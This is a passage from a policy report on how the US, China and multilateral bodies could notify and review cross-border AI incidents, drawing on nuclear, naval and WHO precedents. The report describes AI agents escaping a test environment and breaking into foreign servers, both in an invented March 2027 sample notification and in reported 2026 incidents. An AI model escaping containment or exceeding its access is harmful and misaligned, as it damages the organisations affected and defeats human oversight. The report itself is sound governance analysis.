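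Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they expect military contacts to suffer first when relations worsen, and China has left calls on the military link unanswered. Another argument for civilian hosts is that most of the facts about a civilian AI incident come from a developer, and civilians would carry out most of the useful responses, such as changing passwords or taking a server offline.

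Russia's experience, however, suggests that a military host can keep a line open through very bad relations. Moscow has always kept its end of the nuclear line in the Defence Ministry, and it continued to staff the line after invading Ukraine and suspending New START. Time reported in 2023 that Russian notifications would probably fall below 10 per cent of their 2019 level, but that day-to-day contact between the two Centers continued. China's armed forces might not do the same, because they have much less practice. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as "not at all accustomed" to routine communications without constant oversight from above, which would be a problem for civilian agencies too.

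The best argument for involving soldiers is a warning that failed in January 1995. Norwegian scientists notified the Russian Foreign Ministry before launching a Black Brant XII research rocket, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's early warning system. They detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian Center would have reached the crews, since the Center is in the Defence Ministry. That is plausible, though nobody knows why the original notice wasn't passed on. An AI warning that stops at a foreign ministry could fail in the same way if the people deciding whether to retaliate work elsewhere.

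The two hosts can be different kinds of agency. The State Department has dealt with a defence ministry since 1988. Its own Center has a civilian director and a serving military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh would adapt this arrangement by giving the State Department the director's post and CAISI the deputy's, which would add technical knowledge but leave out a military deputy. In a follow-up proposal, Godek and Elmgren partly address this omission with separate civilian and military subgroups, and would adapt existing defence channels to cover military AI incidents in the physical world.

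The division makes sense for a runaway drone, but the incidents most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding may be civilian accidents that look like military attacks. For those, the best arrangement is probably a civilian host with a military liaison officer on every shift, and a rule that the liaison sees each message within minutes. The American side would also need someone on duty at all hours who can read Chinese. In 2012 the State Department's Center translated from five languages, not including Chinese.

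### A sample notification

Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer finds that its agents have left a closed test and broken into servers in several countries, including China. The developer tells CAISI, and the State Department sends the message below to Beijing at 06:40 UTC on 14 March. The incident and all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | US-2027-003, first message; all facts provisional; please acknowledge by 07:40 UTC | Little |
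| System | About 40 agents running an unreleased general-purpose model from a US developer | **Capability:** the model exists and can run many agents at once |
| Time | Began about 21:00 UTC on 12 March; developer discovered it at 02:10 on 14 March | **Weakness:** the agents ran unnoticed for 29 hours |
| What happened | The agents left a test environment and entered the servers of at least six organisations through an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program. No person ordered this. | **Capability and weakness:** the model can find new flaws, and this one is still open |
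| Containment | Developer stopped all known agents at 03:05 and cancelled their access keys. Stolen passwords may remain on an outside storage service. | **Weakness:** others may be able to collect the passwords |
| Likely effects abroad | Two of the servers are in China, at a port operator and a university; addresses attached. Passwords may be exposed. No sign of disruption. | **Weakness:** the receiver's own exposed systems |
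| Help wanted | Disconnect the two servers, keep their logs from 12 March, and report any activity after 03:05 on 14 March | Little |
| Unknown | Whether the agents reached other organisations; whether anyone else has used the flaw; why the agents left the test | **Weakness:** gaps in the developer's monitoring |
| Next update | By 18:00 UTC on 14 March, or at once if activity resumes | Little |

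The port operator first needs its server's address, the time of the intrusion and a request to disconnect, none of which reveals much about the model. The message does not need to include the developer's name or how the model found the flaw. A duty officer could therefore have standing permission to send the reference, the time, the likely effects abroad and the help wanted, describing the system only as "AI agents from a US developer". The remaining fields could follow a few hours later, after officials have cleared them.

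The flaw in the file-transfer program would be harder to clear. If the program is common, naming it before its maker has a fix gives Chinese intelligence a good idea of where to look for a way into American networks. If the warning omits the name, the port operator might disconnect one server and keep using the same program on ten others. The sender could ask, without saying why, for all of the operator's file-transfer servers to be taken offline, but that might look like an attempt to shut down the port.

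A confidentiality rule would help with some of this. Communications through the Centers are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, and an AI channel could adopt the same rule, which would bar Beijing from publishing the notification to embarrass the developer. But the rule would not stop Chinese officials from using what they had learned. If a flaw is still open, the sender may do better to send the preapproved message straight away and have the program's maker prepare a fix before sharing details of the flaw.

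The field for what the sender doesn't yet know protects the sender if the warning lists six servers and Beijing finds a seventh the next day, even though it is the field a nervous official would most want to delete.

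## Standing commissions that review incidents afterwards

A warning sent within hours will be incomplete, and part of it may be wrong. In the invented case of March 2027, the American developer says it stopped its agents at 03:05. Suppose the Chinese port operator's logs show commands still arriving at 04:00. Some agents may have kept running, a criminal may have found the stolen passwords, or one of the clocks may be wrong. To find out, people from both countries have to compare their records, and the duty officers who passed on the warning don't have the time or authority to do that.

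A standing commission is a permanent body of two or more states that meets regularly to handle questions under an agreement. It can review incidents after they happen, and its members can reword a definition that caused trouble in a real case. Because the same few officials keep meeting, they also learn how their counterparts reason and which of them can get an answer, which is hard to discover during an emergency.

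The founding texts of these commissions can be very short. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) that created the American-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission has six brief articles. The US–China *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, has nine. The table compares these two bodies with three others.

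| Body | Who attends | Meetings | Confidentiality | If the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (US–USSR, 1972) | A commissioner and deputy from each side, with advisers | At least twice a year, and whenever either commissioner asks | Private unless both commissioners consent | They keep talking |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (US–Russia, New START) | A commissioner and deputy from each side, with advisers | At least twice a year unless both agree otherwise | Discussions private, agreements normally public | They keep talking |
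| Incidents at Sea reviews (US–USSR, 1972) | Naval delegations | Once a year | The navies publish little | They keep talking |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (US–China, 1998) | Delegations under an admiral or general, including civilian officials | Once a year, plus working groups and special meetings | Details private; an agreed summary may be released | They keep talking |
| Permanent Indus Commission (India–Pakistan, 1960) | One commissioner from each country, normally an engineer | At least once a year | Annual report to both governments | A neutral expert or a court of arbitration |

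### The missile commissions

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles in the ABM Treaty and froze the number of their missile launchers in a separate Interim Agreement. Under Article XIII of the treaty, which Russian Life (2012) reproduces, the Standing Consultative Commission was to "consider questions concerning compliance". Its *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* let either commissioner raise any matter within the commission's remit at a meeting, even without telling the other side beforehand. The commissioners could also send each other messages between sessions.

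Much of the commission's work was technical. In July 1974, the two sides agreed on procedures for dismantling missile defences and notifying each other when they did so, according to a list of documents from the Federation of American Scientists. The commission met a little more often than the rules required. It finished its 55th session in August 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). By then, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined Russia on the former Soviet side.

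The commission resolved what counted as a test range. The treaty restricted where each side could test missile defences but didn't define those places. The gap mattered because the United States had seen a Soviet air-defence radar apparently tracking missiles during tests, and a radar that can track missiles might become part of a forbidden defence. The agreed text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* defines a test range as any range with a missile defence system or even a single launcher, whether or not the launcher holds an interceptor. It also covers the use of air-defence radars at such ranges. An AI commission would have a similar job if the two governments disagreed about whether a developer's internal network counts as a closed test environment.

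There is some evidence that the commission changed Soviet behaviour. An American account of the treaty, reproduced in Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of America*, says that in every case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern. The American government had reason to present its own treaty favourably, though it also had reason to complain if the Soviets were ignoring the treaty.

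The commission's most famous case does not fit that verdict. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but the Americans didn't believe them.

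The United States and the Soviet Union both knew where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, but they disputed its purpose. The Standing Consultative Commission had no inspectors and no judge to settle the question. The dispute lasted until 1989, when Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with Washington, which probably did more to end the dispute than any argument made in the commission.

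New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, gave its Bilateral Consultative Commission two powers that would be useful for AI. The commission could change technical details in the treaty's protocol without a full amendment, as long as the main rights and duties stayed the same. Either side could also ask it to consider a kind of weapon the drafters hadn't foreseen. A commission with similar powers could add a new type of AI failure to a list of triggers without waiting for the next summit.

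In ordinary years, the New START commission settled matters such as how many missile tests the two sides would exchange flight data on. It failed to settle a Russian complaint that the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launchers in ways that Russian inspectors couldn't confirm. Both governments declared in 2018 that they had met the treaty's limits, but inspections, satellites and thousands of notifications also helped keep them in compliance, so it is hard to say what the commission added beyond resolving problems that would otherwise have hampered the inspections.

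### Reviews between navies

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed one another for much of the Cold War, and some encounters ended in collisions or the loss of aircraft. A book by the naval historian David Winkler lists about 250 hostile encounters, according to *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of the book. The Soviet Union agreed in late 1970 to discuss the problem. After two rounds of talks, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

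The agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval attachés in the two capitals would pass on information about incidents. Delegations would meet once a year to review how the agreement was working. Within a year of signing, the first meeting led to a 1973 protocol in which both sides promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's non-military ships.

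A review can find the cause of an incident, as one did after a collision in 1988. An American cruiser entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, claiming the right of innocent passage, and a Soviet frigate pushed against it to force it out. According to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, the two sides discovered at their annual consultation that they interpreted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea differently. In September 1989 the two governments published a shared interpretation. A telephone line between the ships would not have removed the problem, because each captain had been acting on his own government's view of the law.

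Eurasia Review plausibly credits the agreement with making incidents rarer and less severe, though American-Soviet relations also improved in the early 1970s and late 1980s, which alone would have led to fewer confrontations. The stronger evidence is that officers still found the meetings useful when relations were poor. In July 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, the two navies held their annual review in Rhode Island, and EU Reporter's *#INCSEA* (2017) lists recent Russian interceptions of American aircraft as the sort of event they discuss. A review of Winkler's book from Air University, an American military college, says that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. Crews could drown if a manoeuvre went wrong, so they had a personal interest in having rules, which their political leaders might not share.

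The 1998 agreement between the United States and China created the meetings but gave them no rules of conduct to apply. A separate memorandum in 2014 set rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The meetings now cover both past incidents and the rules. In 2024, officials reviewed safety-related events from the previous few years and assessed how the two forces were applying the memorandum, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. That November's sessions combined a half-yearly working group with the annual plenary, the South China Morning Post's *China, US militaries hold fresh talks* reported. At the latest working group, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, officers who run operations discussed how to reduce unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. The American delegation included the coastguard.

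The agreement provides for a summary signed by the heads of both delegations, but each side also issues its own account. In April 2025 the US military said the talks were about reducing "unsafe and unprofessional" actions by the Chinese navy and air force, according to Marine Link's *US, Chinese Military Officials Discuss Safety* (2025). After the November session, the Chinese navy described an exchange based on "equality and respect" that reviewed typical encounters, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). If each government tells its public that the meetings exist to correct the other, a delegate who concedes a mistake in private takes a risk at home.

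There is little evidence that these meetings have changed how Chinese and American crews behave. The Diplomat's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* summed up one round by saying that "unsafe incidents persist". *Assessing Military and Non-Military Incidents at Sea in the Asia-Pacific* (Strating, 2023) notes that in 2022 American officials accused China of increasingly provocative manoeuvres. But the two sides did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024 (Clark, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*), so the accusations could mean that the talks had achieved nothing, or that encounters became worse without them. More likely, the same bad relations stopped the talks and encouraged the manoeuvres.

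Naval officers have also been unable to settle the dispute behind many encounters. China objects to American military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, while the United States considers the surveillance lawful. In September 2001 the two sides held a special meeting about the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American surveillance plane near Hainan five months earlier. They did not resolve the legal question, and American surveillance flights continued.

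### The Permanent Indus Commission

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divided six rivers between India and Pakistan and created a commission made up of one commissioner from each country. Each commissioner, normally a senior engineer, deals with the other country on treaty matters. Under the treaty, the two countries exchange river data every month, and India must send Pakistan the designs of certain dams before building them. The commissioners can also inspect works on the rivers. By May 2022 the commission had met 118 times, nearly twice as often as the treaty requires. The treaty survived several wars before India suspended its participation in 2025.

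Unlike the other four bodies, the commission can refer questions it can't answer, sending technical differences to a neutral expert and wider disputes to a court of arbitration. When Pakistan objected to the design of India's Baglihar dam, the commissioners could not agree. In 2007 a Swiss engineer acting as neutral expert accepted most of the design but required some changes, including a lower dam, and India made them. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than exists for the maritime talks, because the design before and after the decision can be compared.

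Outside experts might also help with AI incidents if the question is narrow. A neutral engineer could decide whether two sets of logs record the same intrusion, which would have been useful to Hugging Face and OpenAI in July. The US and Chinese governments would probably be much less willing to let a foreigner rule on whether a laboratory had been negligent.

### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

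Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren want the United States and China to set up a comparable body, called the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, before a crisis. Each of its four proposed functions has a precedent in the older commissions.

| Function | Closest precedent | Possible first task |
|---|---|---|
| Develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents | The 1970s definition of a missile test range | Agree what "loss of control" means in English and Chinese |
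| Share information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules | Monthly river data on the Indus | Compare what each country requires developers to report |
| Establish procedures for notifying incidents | The 1974 procedures for notifying the dismantling of missile defences | Draft a short message that a duty officer may send without approval |
| Consult after an incident and review it | Annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement | Go through the Hugging Face break-in, which is already public |

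A coordinating group would run the dialogue and appointed representatives would lead it, much as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the high-level talks that the United States and China held each year under President Obama. Subgroups would do the detailed work. Godek and Elmgren want technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists on both the civilian and the military side. The incident line could be part of such a dialogue or run alongside it, which Elmgren and Koh favour if the talks become permanent.

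Godek and Elmgren take the format from the maritime agreement of 1998, with its regular meetings and expert working groups. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks support this fairly well, since they have lasted more than 25 years despite interruptions, but they are weaker evidence that an AI dialogue would reduce incidents.

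Copying some of the maritime agreement's rules would also be a mistake. It requires both sides to agree on every agenda item and every special meeting, so either China or the United States could keep an embarrassing incident out of the discussion. The Standing Consultative Commission let either commissioner call a session or raise a subject. An AI dialogue should do the same, and it should meet more than once a year. It should keep the maritime rule that the details of consultations stay between the two sides, since developers will say little about an unpatched security flaw if they expect it to become public.

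Godek and Elmgren propose introducing their dialogue in phases. The record of the older bodies suggests starting with definitions and a message format, which officials can agree on without admitting any failure. They could then practise on a few incidents that are already public and harmed neither government before reviewing new ones. The July break-in would be a good first case, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers have published detailed accounts and no Chinese organisation has to defend itself.

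Experienced negotiators may doubt that even this much is feasible. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a poll in which people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues, and others involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, rated twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the specialists in US–China relations rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had an understanding from 2024. A poll of selected experts can't show what the governments will do, but it is a reason to keep the first agenda short.

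### How far the comparison with weapons holds

The missile commissions worked with evidence that each side could collect for itself. In the 1972 Interim Agreement, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites, and not to hide things deliberately from them. American officials could count Soviet missile silos without asking Moscow. When two ships collided at sea, each side also had its own evidence, because both crews were present.

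An AI model is a file that its owner can copy, and satellites can't count the copies. Nor can a satellite photograph of a data centre show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government that wants to know needs some access to the other country's computing facilities, and the burden of monitoring may fall very unevenly. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and China demands proof that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring then applies to the United States, because China has too little computing power to need much. Satellite monitoring created no such imbalance in 1972, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites and missiles to photograph.

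Private ownership of AI models also makes a review harder. A Soviet commissioner represented the government that owned the missiles and could, in principle, get an answer from the officers in charge, but an American official at an AI review would not represent the companies that train the models. Asia Society names nine American agencies and offices with some role in governing advanced AI, and finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to act. An executive order of June 2026 started work on a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but companies take part voluntarily. If a developer refused to hand over its logs, the American delegation might have nothing to present.

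Godek and Elmgren propose including industry in the subgroups. This would bring in the people who know what happened, but they would have good reasons to keep quiet. California is suing OpenAI over the July break-in, so an employee who explained the failure to Chinese officials could create evidence for a trial. Chinese developers in the room would also learn about a competitor's system. It would probably be safer for each developer to give its evidence to its own government, or to independent researchers such as those who examined OpenAI's records after July. A technical official would then present the findings.

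AI systems also change faster than commissions have usually worked. The Soviet and American commissioners took until July 1974 to agree on how to dismantle equipment limited by a May 1972 treaty. In 26 months, a developer may have replaced a model several times. A review should therefore focus on the kind of failure, such as an agent escaping from a test through a software flaw, because the next model may fail in the same way.

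Governments can review AI incidents without negotiating arms control, so the lack of limits on AI matters less than it may seem. The naval agreements of 1972 and 1998, for example, did not limit how many ships their signatories could build.

An incident that crosses a border is also easier to examine than an AI model in general, because it leaves records in two places. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI could each check the other's account of the break-in against its own records. Two governments could do the same if each promised to preserve the relevant logs as soon as either sent a notification or an inquiry. If a near miss never left the developer's computers, the other government would have no records of its own and would have to take the developer's word for what happened.

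## Multilateral notification of nuclear, health and AI incidents

A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal in June 2026, nor would it help any other victim outside the two countries. Two older regimes cover far more countries. Since 1986 states have had to warn one another about nuclear accidents, and since 2007 they have had to report a wide range of disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Both have sometimes worked and sometimes failed badly.

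### The nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and staff first looked for a leak in their own reactors. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

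The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, published non-binding guidelines on warnings of nuclear accidents in 1985. After Chernobyl, governments made such warnings a legal obligation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA, six months and a day after the explosion.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, sets out a two-part duty. A state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA, and every country the release may physically affect, of what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send any information that would help those countries protect people, including the likely cause, the make-up of the release, the weather forecast and monitoring results. The state owes only the data "as then available" and adds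 to them later. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that his company had waited because it wanted more of the facts. Under the Convention, a state could not delay notification for that reason.

It also covers accidents at facilities owned by companies under the state's jurisdiction. This gives a government a strong reason to make its power companies report accidents, since it can't notify other states of accidents it doesn't know about. An AI treaty with the same clause would make the United States responsible for warning other states about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, even though no federal law now requires OpenAI to report them.

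The IAEA has a modest role. It relays each notification to the Convention's parties, IAEA member states and any other country at risk, and gives further details to those that ask. It also keeps a list of national contacts. These contacts and the IAEA's own must be available at all hours. The Convention does not let the IAEA inspect a suspected site or rule that a state has failed to report. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but each may opt out of this when it joins.

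The list of covered facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons. States "may" give notice of accidents outside the list, but do not have to. An AI agreement would probably have a similar gap for military systems, because states are unlikely to promise to report on their weapons to the whole world.

### The ruthenium release of 2017

In late September 2017, filters at monitoring stations across Europe began to collect ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. The amounts were far too small to harm anyone in Europe, but no government had reported an accident. In October the IAEA asked its members for their readings and for any event that might explain them. Dozens replied, but none said the release came from its territory.

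Scientists traced it anyway by running weather models backwards from the readings. By November, France's radiation safety institute had narrowed the origin to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service confirmed high readings in the southern Urals that month, while the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at its Mayak fuel reprocessing plant there. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues, who had pooled more than 1,300 measurements from many countries, concluded that Mayak was the most likely source, a finding Russia has never accepted.

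The Convention requires a warning only if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and the readings abroad were harmless. Russia could therefore have admitted the release and still denied that it had to notify anyone, although the case is usually described as a failure to comply and may have been one. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low, so under an AI treaty with a similar threshold, OpenAI's government might not have had to report an open security hole in Australia's health system.

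The ruthenium case also shows that a release can be located without cooperation from the source, though doing so required data from many stations. The ratio of two ruthenium isotopes also pointed to the reprocessing of recently used fuel. AI incidents usually leave no such signature. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July break-in but could not tell which model was involved.

### Disease outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

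Under earlier rules, the WHO depended on official government reports, which had to cover very few diseases. SARS exposed the weakness of these rules. The first known cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China made no official report until 11 February 2003, by which time rumours were circulating by email.

Governments adopted new International Health Regulations on 23 May 2005, and these took effect on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets the regulations' test. It may take up to 48 hours to assess an urgent event, so the limit is in effect about three days after national authorities learn of it. This is still much shorter than most deadlines for AI developers, which run up to 15 days.

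The more original part of the regulations covers states that do not report health events. The WHO may use reports from any source, including newspapers, doctors and other governments. It must first raise them with the country concerned, which has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If that country declines an offer of help and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share its information with other states.

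This worked well in April 2009, when the WHO's regional office for the Americas asked Mexico about reports of an unusual respiratory outbreak in the state of Veracruz and Mexico confirmed it the next day. The outbreak was soon found to have coincided with the spread of a new influenza virus, and the WHO declared its first international health emergency before the end of the month. Mexico might have reported the outbreak without being asked, but the question made it hard to delay.

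### The first month of COVID-19

The WHO again used its right to use unofficial reports on 31 December 2019. Its office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, and its scanning system picked up a report on ProMED, an email service for disease experts. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow, and described 44 cases. The WHO alerted all member states on 5 January.

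A novel disease had therefore gone from a local web page to a worldwide alert in five days, which compares well with SARS. China's omissions did more damage than those few days. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official approval. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until the 20th. The WHO declared an emergency on the 30th, but an independent panel under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that it could have done so by the 22nd.

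The WHO also had to stay on good terms with the government it was asking for data. In January 2020 its leaders publicly praised China's openness, while recordings later obtained by the Associated Press show officials complaining in internal meetings about how little data they were getting. An AI secretariat would have the same difficulty with the United States and China, where most leading developers are, and perhaps with the developers themselves.

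China's first reply more or less met the duty to notify, but the facts that would have changed other countries' decisions came later. Similarly, a report that an AI agent has escaped is of little use without a list of the systems it has reached. The Convention's list of data is better in this respect because it includes the information a neighbouring state needs to protect itself.

### The 2025 amendments and the American rejection

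The pandemic led states to amend the regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and aim to improve information sharing. According to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), the regulations now have 196 parties, including two countries that are not WHO members.

Under an unusual procedure, states had ten months from formal notice to reject the amendments or enter reservations, as the British government explained to the UK Parliament, and any state that did neither was bound. The separate Pandemic Agreement can bind only states that ratify it (South Centre, 2025). The difference matters for AI because a list of dangerous failures written in 2027 would probably need changing by 2028. If dozens of parliaments had to ratify every change, the list would always be out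 of date.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claims that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns" and travel restrictions. The text does not support this claim, since the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. South Centre calls the rejection misguided and notes that a few other countries rejected the changes, mainly to assert their sovereignty over health policy.

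The United States was already leaving the WHO when it objected to the amendments, but HHS warned that they would bind it anyway unless it rejected them. If the United States objects to an organisation that can only advise, it is unlikely to join an AI secretariat that could inspect OpenAI or publish findings about it. A secretariat that kept a contact list and relayed reports, as the IAEA does under the 1986 Convention, would have a better chance of American participation.

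### Four conditions for a warning

*A legal duty* is the easiest of the four to overrate. The Soviet Union had no duty to warn in 1986 and kept quiet, but the state where the 2017 ruthenium release originated also kept quiet, although the duty was by then in force. China had a duty to report in 2020 and gave only partial information. A duty does make notification routine, and it entitles other states to ask about an incident. Officials who must send a notice, such as the treaty notifications of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, do not have to persuade a minister that sending it is wise.

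With a *secretariat*, a country that has an incident needs to notify only one body. The secretariat keeps the contact list up to date and can ask awkward questions under the agreed rules, so a neighbour does not have to accuse anyone. Mexico in 2009 and China in 2020 both answered when the WHO asked, whereas Sweden in 1986 had to ask Moscow directly and got a denial.

*Independent detection* has the best record. The world learned of Chernobyl, the ruthenium release and COVID-19 through alarms, filters or web pages before any official notification. The sample is skewed, since historians write less about notifications that arrive on time. Even so, a government has much less to gain from silence if it expects others to find out anyway.

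AI incident reporting is weakest on detection. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting rules as a top layer that sits above two others, the data that somebody can observe and the agreed definitions of harm. Even a well-written reporting trigger will not be activated if nobody holds the data. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI had the records.

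Finally, *the state that reports can get help*. On the day in 1986 that states adopted the nuclear notification treaty, they also adopted a convention on assistance in nuclear accidents. The notification treaty also lets a country that has no nuclear activities, but borders a nuclear state that has not joined, ask the IAEA to study a monitoring system for it. The WHO can offer experts and help assess an outbreak. Such help offsets some of the harm that reporting can bring to a state, which in health can include travel bans.

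The country that reports an AI incident will often be the rich one that hosts the developer, so it will need little technical help, though the victims may need a great deal. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from a UN official in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A warning to preserve logs and disconnect a server won't help a small health ministry if nobody there can do it.

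### The AI bodies in late 2026

Several international bodies now deal with AI incidents in some way. The table sets them beside the two older regimes.

| Body | Reports come from | Duty to report | Independent detection | Urgent warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, under the 1986 Convention | States | Yes, at once | National radiation monitors | Yes |
| WHO, under the health regulations | States; also the press, doctors and others | Yes, within 24 hours of assessment | Scans public sources worldwide | Yes |
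| OECD incident monitor | The press | No | Only what journalists have found | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody; it is a template | No | No | No |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies, about their general practices | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Companies and national authorities | Yes, for the EU market | Independent experts can raise alerts | Inside the EU; abroad only by arrangement |
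| UN scientific panel | Published evidence | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and others, in discussion | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The OECD's monitor collects news stories about AI incidents and hazards. Croxton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that databases of this kind probably contain a small fraction of all incidents, and that they suit public accountability better than government use. These databases are also no faster than the press. The monitor could not have recorded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face before the 16th, when the company announced it, or OpenAI's part in it before the 21st.

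The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is a template with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. Officials in different countries could compare reports that follow it, but the framework creates no office to require or receive those reports. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a record of a session in New Delhi in February, still describes international work on incident reporting as "emerging".

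Companies send reports to the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD runs for the G7 group of rich democracies. According to Digital Watch, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann cited 25 organisations when he spoke about coordinated transparency at the New Delhi session. The reports describe how a company tests its models and handles incidents in general, so a developer could submit one without disclosing a break-in that happened later.

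The EU AI Office is the AI body in the table most like the older regimes, because developers are legally required to report to it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to pass on serious incidents involving high-risk systems immediately, through an existing rapid alert system for dangerous products. But the rules are tied to the EU market, so they may not apply to an incident at an American laboratory that harms a hospital in Kenya. Even inside the EU, the shortest deadline for a developer is two days.

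UN member states proposed a scientific panel and an annual dialogue in 2024, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025, as dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) recounts. The panel's first report, released on 1 July 2026, found that governments depend on what developers choose to disclose about safety, according to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* (2026). The July break-in supported this finding within two weeks.

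The panel published a brief on that break-in on 21 September, exactly two months after OpenAI admitted its part. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. This is useful work, of the kind a standing commission would do, but it reached governments far too late to count as a warning and relied on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and their investigators had decided to publish. The Global Dialogue, which meets once a year, can discuss rules for warnings but can't send the warnings itself.

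China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the same day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026). Its published aims include no duty to report incidents.

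Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South's wish for a say in AI. The organisation could act on this by offering its members a shared emergency team. Many of them could be harmed by incidents at foreign laboratories, so a team would be more useful to them than another set of principles. But a body based in Shanghai under Chinese leadership would struggle to get information from American developers, and members might hesitate to tell it about weaknesses in their own networks.

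### New proposals between September and November

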